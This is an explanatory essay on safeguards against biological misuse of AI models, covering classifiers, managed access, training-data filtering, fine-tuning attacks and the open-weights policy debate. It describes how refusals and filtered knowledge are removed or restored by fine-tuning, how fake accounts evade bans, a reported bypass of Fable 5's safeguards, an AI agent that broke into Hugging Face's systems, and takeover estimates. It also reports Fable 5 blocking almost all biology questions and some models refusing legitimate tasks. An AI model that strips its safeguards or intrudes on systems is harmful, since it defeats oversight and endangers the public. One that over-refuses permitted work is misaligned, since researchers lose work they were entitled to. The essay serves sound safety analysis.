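The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, has published a preliminary taxonomy of safeguards against biological misuse. All its member companies have published frameworks that commit them to safeguards, but the Forum notes that these frameworks don't specify which techniques suit biology. The table shows the four groups of safeguards that a developer can apply to its own model. A fifth group is help for outsiders, such as companies that screen DNA orders.

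| Safeguard | Use in language models | Use in biological AI models | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the model knows | Common | Increasingly common, mainly by filtering training data | Useful and dangerous knowledge overlap |
| Train the model to refuse | Common | Only theorised | The underlying ability remains |
| Monitor questions and answers | Common | Only theorised | False alarms block legitimate science |
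| Control who has access | Widespread | Widespread | Checks burden or exclude legitimate users |

Refusal training changes how a model behaves without removing what it can do, so someone with the weights can undo it by fine-tuning. Monitoring and access control don't apply to a stolen or openly released copy, so the approach depends on keeping the weights secure.

### Screening compared with inactivation

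A laboratory can validate its method of inactivating BSL-4 samples because the conditions repeat. It fixes the organism, the volume and the radiation dose, treats some samples, and checks whether anything grows. If nothing grows, the laboratory can expect the same result from the next batch, because a virus can't deliberately adapt to the procedure.

People study filters, but the developer keeps changing both the filter and the model behind it, so a test result from one month may not hold the next. When Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August 2026, it checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm. It did not give the proportion of harmful requests that the classifier missed, whereas a laboratory that could say only that its treatment generally killed the virus would not be allowed to send the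 samples out.

Inactivation also changes the sample, whereas a filter only passes or blocks an answer. If a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker need the same paragraph, no treatment will make it useful only to the researcher.

The Forum lists one experimental idea that comes closer to inactivation. A developer could use distillation to make a specialised model that is good at, say, medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. It isn't clear how well this would stop someone from restoring the missing abilities, and the developer would need a separate model for each purpose.

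### One miss in a thousand

Suppose a filter misses one hazardous request in 1,000, and people make 1,000 such requests, each independent of the others. The filter has a 0.999 chance of stopping each request, so its chance of stopping them all is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 63%. Lowering that to 1% would require a filter that misses only about one request in 100,000.

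Developers can reply that the requests aren't independent, because someone who keeps trying leaves a record. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or ban a user it suspects of breaking the rules. If each blocked request carries a 10% chance of a ban, a user with a single account will make about ten attempts on average before losing it, and the chance of getting a hazardous answer first is only about 1%.

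But a user with 100 such accounts is back to 63%. Bans are therefore only as strong as the checks on opening a new account. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that people who copy the company's models' abilities through distillation often use thousands of fake accounts. The Forum lists identity checks as a possible remedy, but they raise privacy concerns and shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

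The assumption that a filter's misses are independent can also fail in a way that helps attackers, because a request that gets through once will probably get through again. Someone who finds a weakness can keep using it, and can tell others about it, until the developer repairs it. For this kind of failure, how quickly the developer responds matters more than the average miss rate.

Reviewing answers after they go out is still useful, even though it can't retrieve them, because a single answer is rarely enough to do harm. A project that needed 20 hazardous answers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, would take about 20,000 attempts on average and, at the same 10% risk of a ban per attempt, lose about 2,000 accounts. That gives reviewers many chances to notice it. In this respect, a leak through a filter is less dangerous than a leak from a laboratory, where one infected worker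 can be enough to start an outbreak.

There is some evidence that later review catches real people. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The five cases the company described show that monitoring can find trained users as well as amateurs, though nobody outside the company can tell how many similar users it missed. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails against such use.

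Customers' demands for privacy complicate monitoring. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default so it can monitor them. In autumn 2026, it began introducing a system that lets business customers store the conversations on their own cloud infrastructure instead. Automated monitoring continues, but by default the customer does any human review. That seems reasonable for a bank, but it is a weaker check on a research organisation whose own staff might misuse the model.

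### Vetted users

Under managed access, the decision to answer depends partly on who is asking, as well as on the question. The select-agent rules are similar in that the government approves a laboratory and its staff instead of judging each experiment as it happens.

Developers released several frontier models under managed access in 2026, at first because of the models' hacking abilities. In April, Anthropic gave the first Mythos model only to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. It later extended the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of the same partners.

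Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic worked with the government for about two weeks to review the evidence. Both models went out of service, and Anthropic later restored them, though Mythos 5 was at first available only to a set of American organisations. The episode reflected badly on the filters, but it also supports the case for keeping weights inside, because a company can't switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

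Biologists had to wait longer. In September, Anthropic announced the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Accepted researchers can use Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, while the safeguards on other subjects stay in place. The first places for Mythos 5.1 went to American organisations, and by November Anthropic had expanded the programme and was inviting biomedical organisations to apply. OpenAI had set up a similar scheme in 2025 that let vetted institutions use a less restricted version of GPT-5 for biodefence and life-science research.

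These programmes are looser than the select-agent rules because each company can set and change its own conditions. They also share a weakness with those rules. Vetting can confirm that someone is a virologist, but the Forum warns that it may not predict what that person will later want to do. The people Anthropic blocked in September were scientists, and some people like them would presumably pass a credential check, so vetted users still need monitoring.

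For biological AI models, managed access may be the most practical of the safeguards that work on a finished model. A language model's answer is readable, but a biological model may produce a string of letters for a protein that nobody has ever made. Developers don't yet have a good definition of a dangerous output for such models, which is why the Forum describes refusal training and monitoring for them as only theoretical. Managed access avoids this problem by checking the user instead, and researchers in human genomics already apply for access to sensitive data. The Forum also suggests controlling how language models operate biological ones, for example by blocking attempts to automate a dangerous design, but there are so many legitimate uses that it is hard to define which to permit.

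### What it costs biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the block "sometimes comically" broad.

Because attackers are rare, false alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone who means harm, and a filter catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter would then flag about 1,000 innocent questions for every malicious one. Reducing false alarms by 85% would still leave 150.

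In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to its own tests. This mostly helped patients, students and doctors, who could now ask about symptoms or laboratory results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Later that month it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but according to its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), biology and chemistry researchers would have to use Opus models for the time being.

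These researchers may be missing a great deal. When Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins designed by Mythos 5.1, nearly half bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. The restrictions can also make a model look less capable than it is. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that some newer models scored below older ones in the same family on biology tests because they refused risky tasks.

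In *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, the blogger Sørensen complains that the limits have frustrated many people doing legitimate work, including hobbyists. Her example is SpliceCraft, a program for designing plasmids (small loops of DNA that biologists use to carry genes), which she says can no longer use a frontier model. She also argues that filters target the wrong people. Drawing on a Danish government assessment from June 2026, she writes that AI gives people without professional training little advantage but helps competent scientists significantly. A competent scientist with bad intentions asks the same questions about protein structure or keeping a sample stable that thousands of honest scientists ask every day. No single question reveals the purpose, so Sørensen doubts that filtering individual questions can ever solve the problem.

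Anthropic accepts much of this. It says that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and that some medicine begins with something harmful. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from the study of snake venom. But Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion. Because it can't reliably tell the two kinds of work apart, it blocks whole fields for the public and vets the professionals. It argues that a single misuse could be catastrophic, and that the alternative to a very broad filter was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

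That defence is convincing for the launch, when the company had no better filter ready and most customers weren't biologists. It weakens the longer a professional has to wait for access. Sørensen would prefer lighter checks throughout a project, including when materials and equipment are bought. A developer could contribute by reviewing questions later for patterns across many of them, but it would have to let more ordinary virology through in the meantime and would learn more about its users' work. Vetting suits a pharmaceutical company better than a hobbyist, who has no institution to vouch for them. Unless they get into the programme, both still receive Opus 5's answer when the biology filter fires.

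## The case for keeping hazardous data out of the model

Filters on a served model do nothing once someone else has the weights, so some researchers would rather remove hazardous material from the data before training. They argue that if a model never learns this material, its developer has less to screen, a thief gains less from the weights, and an open-weight release is less risky.

Leaving hazardous data out of a model is similar to weakening a pathogen. The American select-agent rules exempt certain weakened strains of listed pathogens because they no longer pose a severe threat, so a laboratory can work on them without registering. The exemption lapses if anyone restores a strain's virulence. The same worry applies to a model, because fine-tuning might put the knowledge back.

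Keeping hazardous data out of training matters most for biological AI models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers usually release these models openly and have sometimes cited data filtering to justify doing so. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that a biological model also can't refuse a request, because it can't take the user's intent into account. Most of its safeguards therefore have to be external, but a gap in what it learned is present in every copy of the weights.

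### Leaving viruses out of a genome model

The best-known case is Evo 2, an openly released genome model. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). They included the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. They wanted to share the model without sharing an ability to design viruses that infect humans.

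The Evo 2 team then checked whether leaving these viruses out of the training data had worked. The model was poor at predicting the next letter in the excluded viruses' genomes. For proteins from human viruses, its scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well mutated versions worked. When the team tried to make it write such proteins, the output was effectively random. But Evo 2 was competitive with leading protein models on bacterial and human proteins, and it outperformed earlier models at predicting which mutations in the non-coding parts of the human genome cause disease. Leaving out the viruses doesn't seem to have hurt the model much outside virology.

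Excluding hazardous data from training has become the standard precaution for genome models, according to *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses, along with any others from the select-agent list, which the US government drew up to control physical samples. Black and colleagues acknowledge that excluding data also removes abilities that could help someone design a vaccine in a pandemic.

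The AI Security Institute has since tested the method more systematically. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models with 35 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and performance on viral proteins fell more in the larger models. This last result is encouraging because larger models might have been expected to fill the gap by generalising from related biology.

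### Filtering text for a language model

Developers can exclude a group of viruses from genome data largely by using the database's labels, which identify the organism each sequence came from, but ordinary text has no labels marking hazardous passages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to find such passages, then trained language models of identical design from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

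The first stage of the filter looked for technical terms, and about 92% of documents contained too few to need further review. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, could then judge the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the first stage had flagged, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main training stage and 9.4% from a shorter final one. A looser version used the classifier for the final training stage and dropped about 5% of the documents in that stage.

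The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the team removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team saw no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

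These models were small, with 6.9 billion weights, and contained far less knowledge than a frontier model. General exams are also a poor test of whether a working virologist would miss the discarded 8%. O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect, though they expect better classifiers to remove less.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the team gave them a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web could therefore look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model. This reply is less reassuring for a frontier model, which can explain and combine what it finds.

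A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness. The company could train a model without the hazardous material and put that material in a separate library, which the model could consult only for vetted users.

Filtering training data works better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into behaving badly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be abusive without knowing any particular facts, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch.

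### Putting the knowledge back

The main objection to all this is that fine-tuning can teach a model what its developer left out, as well as remove its refusals.

Refusals are easy to remove. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI researchers brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss, their company's open-weight language model, close to zero on unsafe requests without making the model less capable.

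Developers can add sturdier protections after training, such as methods that scramble the model's internal handling of dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo these within several hundred steps of further training, where each step is a small adjustment of the weights to a batch of examples. One such method soon failed even when the further training had nothing to do with biology, so a company that adapted a model to its own documents could remove the protection by accident. These methods probably fail because they hide the knowledge without erasing it.

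The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was the limit of the test, and more than ten times as long as the alternatives lasted. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. But none of the defences, alone or together, held when the team both trained the model further and gave it relevant documents. The 300 million tokens were also only about one part in 1,800 of the text originally used to train these models.

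Results like these need outside checking. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for such checks and applies it to 21 open-weight models, notes that researchers often report defences withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that even the best last only several hundred when other teams attack them. The AI Security Institute's 2026 paper still ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, although several of O'Brien's co-authors work at the institute, so the ranking is not wholly independent.

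The evidence on biological models is less favourable. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might undo their precaution. Black and colleagues tested this on a smaller version of Evo 2. They trained one copy further on viruses that infect humans and, for comparison, a second copy on viruses that infect bacteria. The first copy became better than the original model at predicting human viruses it had not seen, but its lead over the second copy was not statistically significant.

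Black and colleagues also asked the models to identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the original and the comparison copy scored about 0.5, the copy trained on human viruses 0.59, and an existing specialised tool 0.8. The further training restored part of the ability, but on this task the retrained copy offered no improvement on the existing tool. Black and colleagues caution that one retrained model might be useful for many other tasks, and that they tested only its predictions, not its ability to design sequences.

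Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist inside a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it. If so, training on the remaining biology data gave the model some of the knowledge its developer tried to withhold. The AI Security Institute summarized its own tests on protein models by calling filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

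The effects of filtering therefore seem to last longer in language models than in biological ones. One plausible reason is that viral sequences sit in public databases in a form that suits training, whereas somebody has to find and assemble good text on a hazardous subject.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They went well beyond removing its refusals and trained it further with OpenAI's best methods. In doing so, they took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further.

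The resulting model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it led by one point. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In outside tests with SecureBio, it was about level with o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold either. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

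The study also found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues had expected gpt-oss to do worse, because o4-mini's biology data had not been halved. The result is awkward for those who favour filtering because it suggests that a moderate cut may achieve very little, but it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed every flagged document. Wallace and colleagues thought the result might also be partly reassuring, since an attacker might not gain much by quickly adding the biology data back.

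The worst-case test was reassuring, but it covered only one model, in 2025. *TamperBench* puts open-weight models only several months behind closed ones, and by mid-2026 Anthropic had judged that its leading model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. If the gap stays that short, models with similar ability could be free to download within a year, unless their developers leave hazardous data out of training. Few developers seem to be testing for this risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

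### Controlling the data itself

Supporters of filtering reply that an attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge still needs data, skill and computing power. O'Brien and colleagues consider computing power a minor obstacle, because someone who can run a hundred steps of training can easily run several thousand more. Skill may not remain much of a barrier either. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers without blocking them, and that retraining a model has historically taken time and expertise. AI agents that write and run code can now supply some of that expertise.

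Data may be the hardest to get. The WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its questions and accompanying text, which were only a harmless stand-in for hazardous data. O'Brien and colleagues think a truly hazardous collection could be substantially harder to assemble, though nobody knows how good it would have to be.

That makes it worth controlling the data as well as the model. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists drew up early safety rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) made the case for them in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that developers had no expert guidance on which data was risky and had to make "their best guess"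 about what to exclude (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). It describes the kinds of data at each level and suggests controls, which accumulate from one level to the next.

| Level | Kind of data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
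| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, access logs, limits on bulk downloading |
| BDL-2 | Data linking animal viruses to traits such as which species they infect | Verified identity, hardware keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Data linking human viruses to traits such as transmissibility and virulence | Approval of each use, work inside a secure research environment |
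| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Advance screening, stricter identity checks and tracking |

The name BDL refers to biosafety levels, but Bloomfield and colleagues say there is "no other relationship between the two systems", so data at BDL-4 need not come from a BSL-4 laboratory. The proposal covers data, which the select-agent rules leave out.

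The secure research environments at the upper levels resemble those that hold medical records, such as OpenSAFELY in England. Researchers send their code to the data, and only checked results come out. If they train a model inside on the most hazardous data, they may not take the raw weights away. The scheme therefore still relies on containing weights there, though for a handful of specialised models instead of every commercial one. Bloomfield and colleagues say that keeping data hidden from the people working with it is an unsolved technical problem, and perhaps an impossible one.

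Under the proposal, Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The board would classify data by objective criteria, such as the family of virus, so that scientists would not have to guess how a vague standard applied to them. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants, whereas much American research oversight covers only scientists with such grants.

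The plan's biggest limitation is that it covers only newly created data. The viral sequences that Black and colleagues used are already public, and nobody can recall them. Data levels could not have prevented that experiment, but they might prevent a more worrying one that used future measurements of what makes a virus spread or kill. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements matter most, because a virus's genome alone is a poor guide to how it will behave in a body. They admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models do this well, the most sensitive data will be less of a bottleneck, and the levels will need redrawing. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, also considers it unsettled whether controls can cover only human pathogens or must cover more.

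Controls could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, considers how controls would have affected the first weeks of 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but somebody has to recognise the outbreak first. In January 2020, vaccine developers started work within days of the virus's genome appearing online, so an exemption would have to take effect almost at once to avoid delaying such work.

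### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly about how much it takes to restore what a filter removed, which researchers can measure. The most informative test would use two language models near the frontier, identical except that one had its training data filtered. An independent team would try to bring the filtered model up to the other's level, first with public data alone and then with the kind of data the upper BDLs would restrict.

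If public data were enough and the training were cheap, filtering would delay an attacker only briefly, and a developer could not fairly cite it as a reason to publish weights. If the team succeeded only with restricted data, there would be a strong case both for controlling that data and for openly releasing filtered models. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that good control of the data would ease worries about publishing models.

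No published experiment comes close to this. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than frontier models, and the AI Security Institute's protein models were smaller still. The measurements would have to improve too. Multiple-choice questions test recall. An average score can also mislead because, as Black and colleagues point out, an attacker can tolerate many failures. They call for tests sensitive enough that a negative result would rule out a danger.

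Filtering also cannot raise an attacker's cost of restoring the knowledge above the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch with the hazardous data included. That cost falls as chips and training methods improve, so a filter could protect a very large model for some years but do little for a small biological one that a university group could rebuild.

Whoever runs the experiment will need a secure facility, because success would produce the model that the filter was meant to prevent. Black and colleagues withheld their code and some details of their methods for a similar reason.

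## The case against containment as the main aim

Locked buildings, filters and cleaned training data are meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, but not everyone thinks that should be the main aim. Defenders of open weights want developers to publish most models because of the good they do. Advocates of resilience expect dangerous abilities to spread anyway and would put the effort into vaccines and early warning. Some safety researchers also think the comparison with pathogens has confused the whole subject.

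### What people want open weights for

Much of what people want from an open model is impossible with one that runs only on its developer's servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, sets out the benefits. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about a model by testing it themselves. Organisations with sensitive records or poor internet connections can run the model on their own machines. People can adapt it to languages and trades that large companies ignore. Publishing weights also spreads the power to build and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries.

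The export control order that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 out of service in June shows the risk of depending on a model that another company hosts. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the order required a licence only for foreign users, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check nationalities in real time. A company running a downloaded model would not have lost access.

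A recent break-in at Hugging Face shows how open weights can help defenders. In July 2026 the company, which hosts open models and datasets, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. To reconstruct what the agent had done, staff gave leading commercial models a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff then ran GLM-5.2, one of Z.AI's open models, on the company's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the passwords and other credentials in the log stayed within the company.

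Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on served models. If the company had joined a vetting scheme before the attack, its investigators could have got past the filters, but they would still have had to send the log to someone else's computers.

Eight days after that disclosure, 25 companies and organisations, including Hugging Face, Microsoft and Meta, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also leak or fail, in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that defenders need models of similar ability if attackers have advanced AI.

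Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with much of the letter and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he fears the reverse in biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while building a defence takes years.

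The letter's signatories discuss cyberattacks but never mention biology, so they leave this serious objection unanswered. A security team that finds a flaw with a model's help can often fix it by changing some code, and can send the fix to millions of computers. But a biologist who designs a vaccine with a model's help still has to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate people.

Both sides have money at stake. Axios pointed out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it holds. But Google and OpenAI, which also offer mostly closed models, signed the letter within days, so commercial interest doesn't explain every position.

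### Judging a release by the risk it adds

Defenders of open weights don't usually claim that publishing a model is harmless. They ask how much risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and libraries, which researchers call the marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia, gives its six steps:

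1. Specify the threat: who might do what, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much publishing the weights would add to the risk.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research on threats such as biological weapons was too limited to show how much risk open models added. Early studies had suggested that the chatbots of 2023 added little risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), people who had only the internet found information related to biological weapons about as often as people who also had a chatbot. Those findings are weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far more capable.

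OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than usual when it assessed gpt-oss, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. Wallace and colleagues compared a version of gpt-oss they had trained to be dangerous with three unmodified open Chinese models. This comparison was strict because an attacker could have trained the Chinese models further too, which would have made gpt-oss seem to add less risk.

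The test can go wrong when developers apply it to one release at a time. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk from everything already available, an increase many people would accept. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was, although no single developer added much. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. A fixed limit on the total risk would prevent it, but somebody would have to set the limit and every developer would have to respect it.

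Tse and colleagues would set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, since a developer can't add safeguards to copies it no longer controls. This is a significant concession, because the group includes an open-weight developer. They also suggest that the added risk comes mostly from well-resourced groups, because serving and retraining the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill. That is somewhat reassuring about lone amateurs, but less so about the competent scientists who, in Sørensen's view, gain most from AI.

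### The American debate

Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration saw no immediate need to restrict open models in July 2024. The question came up again in July 2026 because of China. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open model that rivals the best American ones in several areas, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs of a possible ban on leading Chinese models.

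U.S. officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese open-weight developers, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. After an outcry in Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any of the developers for copying American models through distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

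Amodei opposed a ban too. He pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists from using them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks China might agree to tests for biological risk because a pandemic would threaten it as well. He also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

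In August the White House discussed with AI companies a framework for testing powerful models, but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the government tests would be voluntary and would cover closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities, while open American models would be exempt. Exempting open models seems backwards for containment, because a company can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one.

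Congress has concentrated on where models come from. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models in American companies. The two chairmen compare the models to the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. They say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars in computing.

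Even so, the committees want more open weights, as long as they are American. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). In September, a House subcommittee passed a bill with similar aims, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. It would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and assess foreign ones for dangers that include biological threats, according to its sponsor's announcement, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

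Most of this debate is about trade, spying and dependence on China. A would-be terrorist can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one. Hedlin (2026) comes closer to the problem of containment in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, arguing that the government should make safer open models a national priority.

Some members of Congress would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released.

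### Putting a number on the harm

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the harms and benefits of open release. He considered models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and compared a world where developers publish such models with one where nobody does so and the closed versions have good safeguards.

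Greenblatt expects open release of these models to kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly because of a small chance of a catastrophe. He estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and thinks open models would raise the chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An increase of 0.1% would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest must come from a higher probability, worse pandemics, or one attack inspiring others. Greenblatt takes all three seriously. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent.

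He then values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which also allows for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset it, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same models as a service, and he doubts that it would. If these were the only effects, he would judge such releases harmful on balance.

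Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the harms, because he worries more about humans losing control of AI. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of humanity to die from takeover and other AI-related causes. Open weights help researchers outside the big companies work on keeping AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

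This step decides the result, so two people who agree on every biological figure in the estimate could still reach opposite conclusions. A fifth of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so open release would have to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000 to make up for a year's 100,000 deaths. Someone who expected AI to kill 1.6 million people instead would need a reduction of one part in 16, which is a large effect to expect from some additional research.

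Readers challenged both halves of the calculation. One found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open models, and said these researchers mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit without publishing their most capable models. Another thought terrorists seldom try to do as much damage as they can. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts are enough to justify probabilities as small as his. A third worried that a state such as North Korea, which probably couldn't build a frontier model, could retrain a published one.

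Greenblatt would not campaign for these releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thinks people who worry mainly about takeover should not campaign against them. He adds that the benefits would shrink a good deal if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

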